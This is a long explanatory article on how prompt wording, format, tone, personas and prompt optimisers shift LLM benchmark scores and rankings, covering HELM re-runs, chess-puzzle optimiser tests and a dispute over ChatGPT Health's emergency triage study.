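| LLaMA-2 | Spaces instead of colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4% | 83% |
| Flan-T5-XL | "Write a word that lacks the letter" instead of "excludes the letter" | 19% | 81% |
| Flan-T5-large | The same change | 54% | 12% |
| text-davinci-002 | A colon instead of a comma before two possible rhymes | 8% | 85% |

The LLaMA-2 task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype, and the scoring considered only the four valid labels. A model that didn't know the answers and guessed at random would get about a quarter right if the labels were equally common, so a score of 4% means that the colons pushed the model towards wrong labels.

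Every score in the letter task is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests one question for each letter of the alphabet. If so, Flan-T5-XL went from 5 right answers to 21 when the prompt used "lacks". The same wording lowered the score of a smaller Flan-T5 model, so "lacks" isn't simply the clearer word.

Part of the 77-point gain in the rhyme example probably comes from a change in meaning. With a comma, the question has the form: Which word is a rhyme for "light", "night" or "table"? A careful reader could take this as a request for a new word that rhymes with any of the three. Replacing the comma after "light" with a colon removes the ambiguity.

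Rewording or reformatting a prompt can also change how models rank. On one task from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, a model called T0pp ranked first of eleven under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose that pair of paraphrases because their rankings agreed least, and each was tested on only 100 questions, so chance contributed to the difference. Sclar and colleagues also found reordering in a less selective comparison, between the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one version led by at least 2 points under one prompt layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different layout.

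A prompt layout that suits one model may not suit another, so an evaluator can't easily avoid the effect of layout by finding a good one. Improving the layout one step at a time doesn't help much either. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy kept moving in the same direction in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

### Right answers that the scoring misses

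Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and scored the results with both the benchmark's usual automatic method and an LLM judge. The judge, a second language model, was given the question, the answer key and the reply, and checked whether the reply matched the key.

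The usual way to score multiple-choice questions was to compare the probabilities of the answer letters. This can fail when a template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows the instruction will start with "I", so the bare letters all have tiny probabilities at that point, and the most probable letter may not be the option the model was about to choose. The model can then be marked wrong even if its full reply would have been correct.

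Written answers have a similar problem. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, replies are usually scored by how many words they share with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "50 years", the reply "fifty years" matches one word of two and gets half a mark.

Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge also reduced the variation for two older models, so newer training doesn't explain the result. The usual, rigid scoring had also understated the ability of one of these, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which averaged 37% under that method and 56% with the judge.

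A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent algebraic expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

Some sensitivity remained. Human annotators marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark as right or wrong, using one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions and changed under at least one template for the other 27%. The average score can stay the same despite these changes because they cancel out. On GPQA Diamond, the verdict was the same under every template for only 52% of the questions. Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of these questions, and a change of template can easily change a guess.

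Hua and colleagues make a good case that the largest reported swings exaggerate how much a model's answers change. The 76-point gap came from comparing label probabilities, the kind of scoring they criticise. But whether a swing is an artefact depends on how the model is used. If a company's software reads only the first letter of each reply, a correct answer in the wrong format is a real failure.

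Results from newer models haven't settled the dispute either. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that frontier models are sensitive to prompts in a way qualitatively similar to smaller open models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid phrasings they weren't trained on.

Built-in reasoning doesn't reliably make models more consistent across paraphrases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at a recorded sequence of actions and score how well it carried out an instruction. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 became more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less consistent. The models output a score, so the inconsistency can't come from a grader failing to recognize a synonym in the answer. This task is very different from question answering,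 so the result may not carry over to it.

### Testing with many prompts

If no single template is neutral, an evaluator can use many and report the spread, but testing 100 templates in full would take 100 runs. Sclar and colleagues reduced the work with a program that tries every layout on a few questions, then concentrates half the budget on the layouts that look best and the other half on those that look worst. For GPT-3.5 this cost less than $10 per task on average. The method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* takes about as much computation as two to four ordinary runs, even with hundreds of prompts.

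Reporting a model's best score requires testing more prompts than reporting its average. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same standard deviation on ARC-Challenge as more than 100. But the gap between the best and worst scores keeps growing as prompts are added, because a new prompt can only widen it or leave it unchanged. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

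Checking machine-written paraphrases by hand may be unnecessary. Mizrahi and colleagues found that leaving in the incorrect ones, 10% to 16% of the total, would have barely changed the models' rankings. They also found that a benchmark's own template can inflate scores. Four OpenAI models did better with the original instruction than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases.

It may be possible to spot weak prompts before running them. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 9,000 variants of a prompt for sorting software requirements on five open models. Measurable features of the text, such as word length and sentence structure, predicted about 40% of the variation in performance. Patterns that make a text hard for people to read tended to lower the models' scores, while variety of vocabulary didn't matter. The study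 covered one task with two possible labels, and the variants changed only the definitions of those labels. Still, it suggests that ordinary advice about clear writing is a reasonable starting point for writing prompts.

### Politeness, threats and format instructions

Much popular advice about prompting concerns tone, such as saying please or pressuring the model. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question 100 times with each wording.

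GPT-4o's overall results did not clearly differ between the two wordings. For GPT-4o-mini, "please" increased the share of questions the model got right in most attempts by 6.6 percentage points. This was the only significant difference in six comparisons.

Wording had a much larger effect on some individual questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another question 63 points more often with the other wording. With 100 attempts per wording, chance alone would make the largest of 198 differences about 20 points, so it doesn't explain differences of 60. The swings were probably this large because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token each time. If two answers are almost equally probable, a slight shift in their probabilities can then change the answer in most of the attempts.

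None of this helps users, because they can't tell in advance which wording will help with which question. But someone who tries a polite prompt and a rude one on a single question could easily conclude that one of them works.

Specifying the answer's format affected consistency more than politeness did. The standard prompt included a line telling the model how to phrase its answer. GPT-4o got 30% of the questions right in all 100 attempts with that line and 21.5% without it. The share it got right in most attempts was nearly the same, at 47% with the line and 46% without it.

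A guesser would almost never meet the strictest standard, which requires getting the same question right 100 times in a row. It is therefore misleading to compare GPT-4o's result at that standard with the 25% that a guesser would score, as Meincke and colleagues do when they conclude that the model was barely better than chance.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, went further and threatened the models. They put one of several openings before each of 570 questions from MMLU and ran each version ten times. The threats included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." These were some of the average scores, in percent:

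| Model | No opening | Very polite | Very rude | Flattery | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by just over one. The gain is statistically significant, but the test treats ten runs of the same questions as separate observations, so it shows that the effect is stable on these 570 questions and is only weak evidence about others. The losses of the two smallest models are too big to dismiss, but accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong answer letter from a reply that responds to the threat and gives no letter.

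Contrary to the usual advice, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o scored higher with very rude prompts (84.8%) than with very polite ones (80.8%) in a 2025 test with 50 questions, a difference of two questions. When they repeated the test in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), Cai, Shen and colleagues tested the effect of tone on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. Rudeness lowered the scores of the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects, but the effect mostly disappeared when they pooled the subjects. They made 54 comparisons, so two or three would look significant by chance. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found similarly small effects from adding emotion to prompts. Encouragement raised accuracy by about 2%, and anger lowered it by 0.1%.

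The safest reading is that ordinary courtesy or rudeness hardly affects the average score of a mid-sized or large model, while extreme openings can greatly lower a small model's score. Evaluators have no reason to include either in a prompt.

### Expert personas

Another common tip is to give the model a role, such as "You are a mathematician." Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this on six open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 12 personas, each in three lengths. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version (one sentence) and 66.3% with the longest (about 150 tokens). These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU has enough questions that a fall of 3.6 points is well beyond sampling error.

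Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. But they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, the method that Hua and colleagues found so unstable. They chose it to measure the model's knowledge independently of its ability to follow a format, but it may have made the scores depend more on that ability.

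With personas matched to the subject, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. In the social sciences it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. The "expert" persona for those subjects was only a description of a helpful assistant, which more plausibly shifted the probabilities of the answer letters than removed the model's knowledge of social science. Mistral-7B lost just 1.4 points. Without a rerun that scores written answers, it is unclear how much of Llama's drop is a real loss of capability.

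The Wharton politeness test provides a little evidence from written answers. Its standard prompt told GPT-4o that it was "a very intelligent assistant", and Meincke and colleagues found no sign that removing this description noticeably changed average performance.

Personas did change behaviour. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that one model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades longer replies from 1 to 10, expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 points and lowered the score for coding by the same amount. Each category has only ten questions, so these figures are uncertain. The broader pattern is plausible, because a role sets a reply's tone and structure, which a judge can reward, but adds no knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law.

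A persona therefore belongs among the prompts an evaluator tries, rather than in a template given to every model. Hu and colleagues found that models trained more to follow system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) reacted more strongly to personas. Giving every model the same persona could change how they rank.

### Seventeen prompts for a thermodynamics exam

Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, tried most of these kinds of prompt on one subject, undergraduate thermodynamics. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions and used the 33 without diagrams to test 17 prompts on GPT-4o. The prompts included plain requests, several forms of step-by-step reasoning, an expert persona, emotional appeals and instructions to eliminate wrong options.

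Average accuracy over three runs was 36% with the worst prompt and 54% with the best, a difference of six questions. When the same prompt was run repeatedly, the standard deviation was 5 points for single runs and about 3 points for three-run averages. If all 17 prompts had been equally good, the highest average would still have exceeded the lowest by about 10 points by chance. The prompts did affect accuracy, but by less than the measured 18 points.

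Plain prompts did about as well as several elaborate ones. The persona and the emotional appeals were also in the upper group, so the harm Hu and colleagues measured didn't appear here. Eliminating options worked poorly.

Geißler and colleagues then kept a plain prompt and damaged the questions, at two levels of severity. They ran each version ten times, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points:

| What they damaged | Original | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
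|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and grammar | 52% | 40% | 43% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 52% | 41% |
| Technical terms | 52% | 53% | 49% |

GPT-4o handled a few spelling mistakes well, and also "gas step" in place of "process of an ideal gas", but it did less well with "Wich proces of ideal gas is charactrised by these changes". Unclear phrasing lowered performance the most, even at the moderate level. However, the less clear version in the paper's example also drops "ideal", which is a physical condition, so some of the loss may come from missing information, even though the researchers intended every version to keep the same content and answer.

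Typing errors can reduce accuracy more in arithmetic. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so better instructions don't necessarily make up for errors in the question.

Changing the model affected scores far more than changing the prompt did. With the same plain request, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 20% of the text questions right and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got 88%. None of the 17 prompts brought GPT-4o close to 88%, so the wording of the prompt explains little of its low score.

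### Four related tasks in a row

The questions in these experiments were supposed to stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions too, but kept them easy. Google DeepMind and other Google teams published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in families of four. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

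The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to get everything in a family right, their average fell to 85.8%. All five succeeded at least once in every family.

Most of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure matters to anyone who needs all four answers to be correct, but it isn't evidence of a weakness that the single-try score missed. Weaker models did much worse, and the lowest family score among 12 representative models was 18.6%.

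The researchers also kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the 97% does not estimate how models do on simple questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

The prompts in a family are closely related tasks, not paraphrases. A model may count the mugs correctly in one picture and miss one in the next only because the second picture is harder. To test wording alone, an evaluator would have to keep the same picture and correct answer and change only the wording of the question.

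## Re-running the HELM leaderboard with better prompts

The HELM leaderboard usually gives every model the same prompt. Its software, described in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, runs many benchmarks through one interface and lets anyone read the individual prompts and replies. Those public records make it a good place to measure how much using the same prompt for every model affects the rankings.

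*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) re-ran seven HELM benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. Three were general (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four were medical: MedCalc-Bench (calculating values such as risk scores from patient notes), Medec (spotting errors in clinical text), and two sets of exam questions, HeadQA and MedBullets. The first version of the paper covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the four. An expanded version, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, added two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

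### Five prompts and two optimisers

The baseline was HELM's own hand-written instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning. The other four prompts came from DSPy, a programming framework for building prompts. A DSPy user specifies a task's inputs and outputs, and the software writes the prompt (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025, *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*).

The simplest DSPy prompt kept HELM's instruction but put it in a wrapper, a standard layout with named fields for the input and the output. The chain-of-thought version added a field for reasoning before the output. The last two prompts came from optimisers that also searched for worked examples. One was BFRS (Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search), which works like this:

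1. The model answers a set of training questions. Whenever an answer scores well enough, the program keeps the question, the model's reasoning and the answer as a possible example.
2. The program draws random sets of up to three examples and puts each set into the prompt.
3. It scores the resulting prompts on validation questions, which are separate from the training questions, and returns the best one.

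Medprompt and BFRS both use the model's own successful reasoning as examples. Medprompt picks new examples for every test question, while BFRS picks one set for the whole benchmark.

The other optimiser, MIPROv2, searches for instructions as well as examples. A language model is given a summary of the data, some examples and the record of earlier attempts, and writes candidate instructions. There are too many combinations of instructions and examples to test them all, so MIPROv2 uses the results of earlier trials to estimate which choices are common in high-scoring prompts and rare in the others, and tries a combination of those next. To save money, it scores most candidates on small batches and only occasionally runs the highest-scoring ones on all the validation questions.

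Neither optimiser saw the test questions. These were the first four models' average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| Wrapper only | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Wrapper with chain-of-thought | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| BFRS | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
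| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

### Reasoning accounts for most of the gain

Across all six models, the average score was 60.5% at baseline, 61.4% with the wrapper, 66.2% with chain-of-thought and 66.3% with the optimisers. Asking for reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement, and searching for better instructions and examples added almost nothing on average. The best method for each model raised scores by about 6 points on average, ranging from 2.3 for o3 Mini, which reasons without being asked, to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B.

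The clearest case is MedCalc-Bench, where a model has to find several values in a patient's notes and combine them. Claude scored 21.0% at baseline, 20.6% with the wrapper and 35.3% with chain-of-thought, while o3 Mini stayed at about 34% throughout. Chain-of-thought therefore closed a 13-point gap between the two models. One of MIPROv2's instructions for medical calculation described a busy emergency room and warned that the patient's life might depend on the model's accuracy, but none of the four models did noticeably better on MedCalc-Bench with MIPROv2 than with chain-of-thought.

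HELM could have gotten most of this improvement without any tuning by using the chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt adds the same text for every model, so it is still static. The averages are therefore better evidence against the static prompt HELM chose than against static prompts in general.

Aali and colleagues call it the most cost-effective option because it added only 164 tokens to the prompt, compared with about 1,700 for the optimisers. They left output tokens out of this comparison because they had capped every reply at fewer than 200. But output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. For Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) lists an output price five times the input price. At that ratio, 150 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 750 tokens of prompt. The cap may also have cut off the reasoning on hard questions, in which case the study's highest scores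 are still too low.

Aali and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why tuning adds so little once a model reasons. If a prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, changing the prompt can't shift the probabilities of the answers by more than it shifts the probabilities of the chains of reasoning. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%. The favoured answer stays ahead unless the new prompt moves at least 25 points of probability, half the 50-point margin. They argue that reasoning widens this margin because the model averages over many valid routes to the answer. But they ran each question only once, at temperature 0, so the model followed a single route. The argument therefore doesn't explain these results, though it may apply to majority voting over many samples.

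### How GPT-4o overtook Gemini on GSM8K

On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o under HELM's prompt and trailed it under all the others:

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 84.0% | 81.1% | −2.9 |
| Wrapper only | 77.3% | 84.6% | 7.3 |
| Wrapper with chain-of-thought | 83.1% | 90.7% | 7.6 |
| BFRS | 84.2% | 90.4% | 6.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 83.5% | 89.8% | 6.3 |

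The test had 1,000 questions. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, Gemini's lead at baseline was about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. When both models received the same DSPy prompt, GPT-4o led by more than four standard errors under every prompt, so its lead doesn't depend on picking each model's best result.

Adding the wrapper changed the order even without a request for reasoning. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points and Gemini lost 6.7. Both models may already have been writing out steps under HELM's prompt, as scores above 80% suggest. An output field with no place for reasoning might then have led Gemini to skip some of those steps. That would also explain why adding a reasoning field returned Gemini's score roughly to where it started.

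The other reversals in the first version are weaker. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 77.1% to 76.3% at baseline, and Claude led 80.6% to 78.4% when each model had its best prompt. The 95% intervals for the best-prompt scores overlap (78.1% to 83.1% for Claude and 75.3% to 81.5% for o3 Mini). On MedCalc-Bench, Claude finished ahead by 0.6 points, or six questions, which is effectively a tie.

Four models make six pairs on each of the seven benchmarks, or 42 in all, and three of those pairs changed order. The ranking by overall average didn't change. With six models, rankings changed on five of the seven, but six models make 15 pairs per benchmark, so there were many more chances for two close scores to swap.

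Choosing the best of five methods by their test scores slightly inflates the reported score, an effect known as the winner's curse. This hardly affects the main result, because chain-of-thought alone raised the six-model average by 5.7 points. It matters more for ranking reversals based on a lead of a point or two, especially with only one run per prompt.

### When the layout alone adds nine points

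On GPQA, the wrapper raised o3 Mini's score from 57.6% to 66.6%, about 40 more correct answers out of 446. Adding the reasoning field made no further difference. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 40.4% to 55.8% with the wrapper. A new layout doesn't give a model more scientific knowledge, so the most likely explanation is that HELM's scoring missed some correct answers at baseline because they were in the wrong form.

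In an earlier HELM evaluation, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) used a method that requires the model to reply with a letter. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, so they had to add "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues describe a similar failure on GSM8K in *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026). A model correctly worked out that Tom has 91 trees left and ended its reply with "91 trees left after 10 years". The scorer took the last number, 10, as the answer and marked the reply wrong. An optimiser then produced a prompt that told the model to make its final answer stand out at the end, and the scorer marked the same model's new reply correct.

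Reading HELM's stored replies and counting the correct answers that the script missed would test this explanation for GPQA. If rescoring brought o3 Mini close to 66%, the problem with the baseline would be the scoring, and a more flexible scorer would fix it for every prompt. If it didn't, the wrapper must have changed the answers themselves. For Llama, that could mean the new layout left more room for written steps.

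The wrapper also lowered some scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 45.5% to 41.7% on GPQA and from 90.6% to 86.4% on HeadQA. The wrapper's average gain was less than a point because larger gains and losses mostly canceled out.

Optimisers can also lower scores, particularly when they have little data. MIPROv2 lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 64.7% to 56.5%, with only 35 training and 35 validation questions available. On a set of 35, each question is worth 2.9 points and a score of 65% has a standard error of about 8 points, so an optimiser can easily choose a prompt that is worse than the one it started with. An evaluator should therefore include the original prompt in the final comparison.

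A weak starting prompt makes an optimiser look better than it is. Lemos and colleagues used MIPROv2 to rewrite a basic instruction for detecting faulty code, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 74.0%. The task was a yes-or-no question, and the basic instruction scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so much of the gain may have come from repairing a misleading prompt.

### Identical prompts or individually tuned ones

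In 2024, Mai and Liang argued for testing all models with identical prompts. Developers were publishing MMLU scores obtained by different methods, as in Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, and often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. Mai and Liang tested 25 models with standard prompts and published every prompt and reply. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, while 16 of the 17 open models scored within 2 points of their reported results. Either the developers of closed models had used prompts that suited their own models, or HELM's prompt suited those models badly, and outsiders can't tell which without the developers' prompts.

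HELM's designers also wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". A model that needs a specially tuned prompt is less useful to people who won't write one, and testing with a static prompt exposes that weakness. Tests with a static prompt are also inexpensive to run, and other researchers can repeat them exactly.

It is hard to treat every model identically, though. Besides the extra instruction for Claude 3, Anthropic's software required a special format for Claude 2. More recently, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) gave every model the same zero-shot set-up, turned off thinking where it was optional and excluded models whose thinking couldn't be turned off. This makes the comparison even, but it tests the models without a feature that many users would leave on.

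Mizrahi and colleagues recommended comparing each model's best score across prompts when building a product around one good prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues tested five unnamed models from 2024 on eight tasks, before and after optimising the instructions for each model. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, −1 if every pair swaps and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep their order. The average was only 0.23. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and took first place from a closed model, which rose from 85.0% to 89.7%.

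That figure probably overstates how unstable the rankings were. The GSM8K test had 300 questions, and all five models began between 80.7% and 85.0%, with a standard error of about 2 points each, so the original order was partly due to chance. Each optimisation also ran only once. The winner was the model that had lost marks for writing "after 10 years", so some of its gain came from how its answers were scored.

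*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a much smaller effect across 15 models. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models moved several places in the ranking, mostly near the middle, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to do that. The gap between strong and weak models remained with every prompt. A fixed prompt is therefore usually enough to rule out weak models, but a buyer choosing among a few close contenders should tune the prompts first.

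Tuning the prompt for only some models is the least fair arrangement. *One prompt is not enough* simulated this on an embedding-model leaderboard that lets contributors supply their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults meaningfully changed the rankings, so a single contributor could distort them without cheating.

Supporters of tuning can answer the fairness objection by giving every model the same optimiser, practice questions and budget. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since one DSPy optimisation costs between a few cents and tens of dollars. Anyone can rerun the final prompt if the evaluator publishes it. Mai and Liang also co-wrote Aali's study, and a leaderboard can combine the two approaches by publishing one score under a common prompt that allows reasoning and another under a prompt tuned within a stated budget.

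### Prompt optimisers on 2026 models

The models in Aali's study are now old. The best MMLU-Pro score in the study was 80.6%, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 92.4% in Vals AI's tests. HELM is unlikely to publish an update, because its leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since 1 June 2026 under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

The most useful later test, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), ran six optimisers on eight models, several of them from 2026. Each model received a chess position and a list of legal moves, and solved a puzzle only if it found every move in the solution. There were 559 training puzzles and 559 test puzzles, far more than the 35 questions MIPROv2 had for MMLU-Pro. The researchers repeated each optimisation three times.

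Two of the optimisers learn from written feedback as well as scores. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) has a language model read the failed attempts, diagnose the errors and rewrite the prompt. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on some of the questions, even if its overall score is lower, so that later versions can reuse its useful ideas. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts at the same questions, then adds a rule or a successful example to the prompt.

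These were the average scores for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Plain instruction | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | 30.1 | No better prompt found |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
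| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from third to first. It closed a gap of more than 5 points with Muse Spark, but its final lead was only about a point, so that reversal is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing from any of the six optimisers, and MIPROv2 left five of the eight models below their baseline.

The results partly support Aali's finding that prompts make less difference for models that reason. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, and neither improved significantly. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote about 14 tokens per move at baseline, and all three improved. But Claude Haiku also replied briefly, and its gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

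The choice of optimiser can favour a model, just as the choice of prompt can. SIMBA added 7.6 points to Flash Lite's score and GEPA only 0.7, while DeepSeek gained more from GEPA. Anyone running a leaderboard with the same optimiser for every model would therefore still have to justify that choice, or else run several. Repeating an optimisation can also give a different result. With COPRO, which searches only for instructions, Flash Lite's scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three runs.

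Optimised prompts raised models' scores on short tactical chess puzzles, which cover only one part of the game, but didn't clearly improve their play. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against a strong chess engine from each of ten starting positions. The average quality of their moves didn't improve significantly.

The researchers also tried each model's best prompt on the other models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score and 16 lowered it. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, so a leaderboard that used it as the common prompt would have favoured Flash Lite. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with a prompt tuned for a much weaker model and only 16.3% with the best of the six optimisers run on DeepSeek itself, so its tuned score was still below what it could achieve.

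## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing how well it performed triage, or judging the urgency of medical problems. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

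Critics replied that much of this failure came from the way the researchers had asked. But clinicians had written the cases in orderly detail and specified exactly how the model should answer. The researchers also released their cases, so others could change the answer format and see whether the failures remained.

### The cases and the answer rules

The paper's published *Peer Review File* describes the study's design. Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that also included measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The researchers varied each of the 60 cases in 16 ways by changing the patient's race and gender, adding obstacles to getting care, and having a friend or relative play down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to set the right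 level of urgency, and they agreed closely. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, the main critique of the study, reprint one of the prompts. In it, a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes lists his symptoms, history, vital signs and seven laboratory results. The prompt then sets these rules for the answer:

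- Use only the information in the message.
- Explain the results in plain language, in at most 150 words.
- Choose one letter: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now).
- State a confidence level from 0 to 100%.
- Choose a letter even if you would normally ask clarifying questions.

Only 4 of the 60 cases had D as the sole right answer. They covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), each in two versions. Each of the 4 cases had 16 variations, so there were 64 emergency responses. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them, which gives the 51.6%.

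ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, so the headline figure averages two very different results. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real emergencies the product would miss, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers included.

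The same referee asked whether the researchers had tried other prompts, and suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tested no other wording, and had chosen the fixed format because it made the results reproducible and left less to interpretation. They added to the paper's limitations that a single letter can't capture the hedged advice a model might give in open conversation. They don't appear to have replied publicly to the later critique, but this exchange addresses much of the same criticism.

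They also argued that their prompts, if anything, favoured the product. If it failed with complete and well-organised information, they wrote, its performance with patients' incomplete messages was "unlikely to be superior". They were assuming that the experts' prompt was close to the best case, which other researchers could test.

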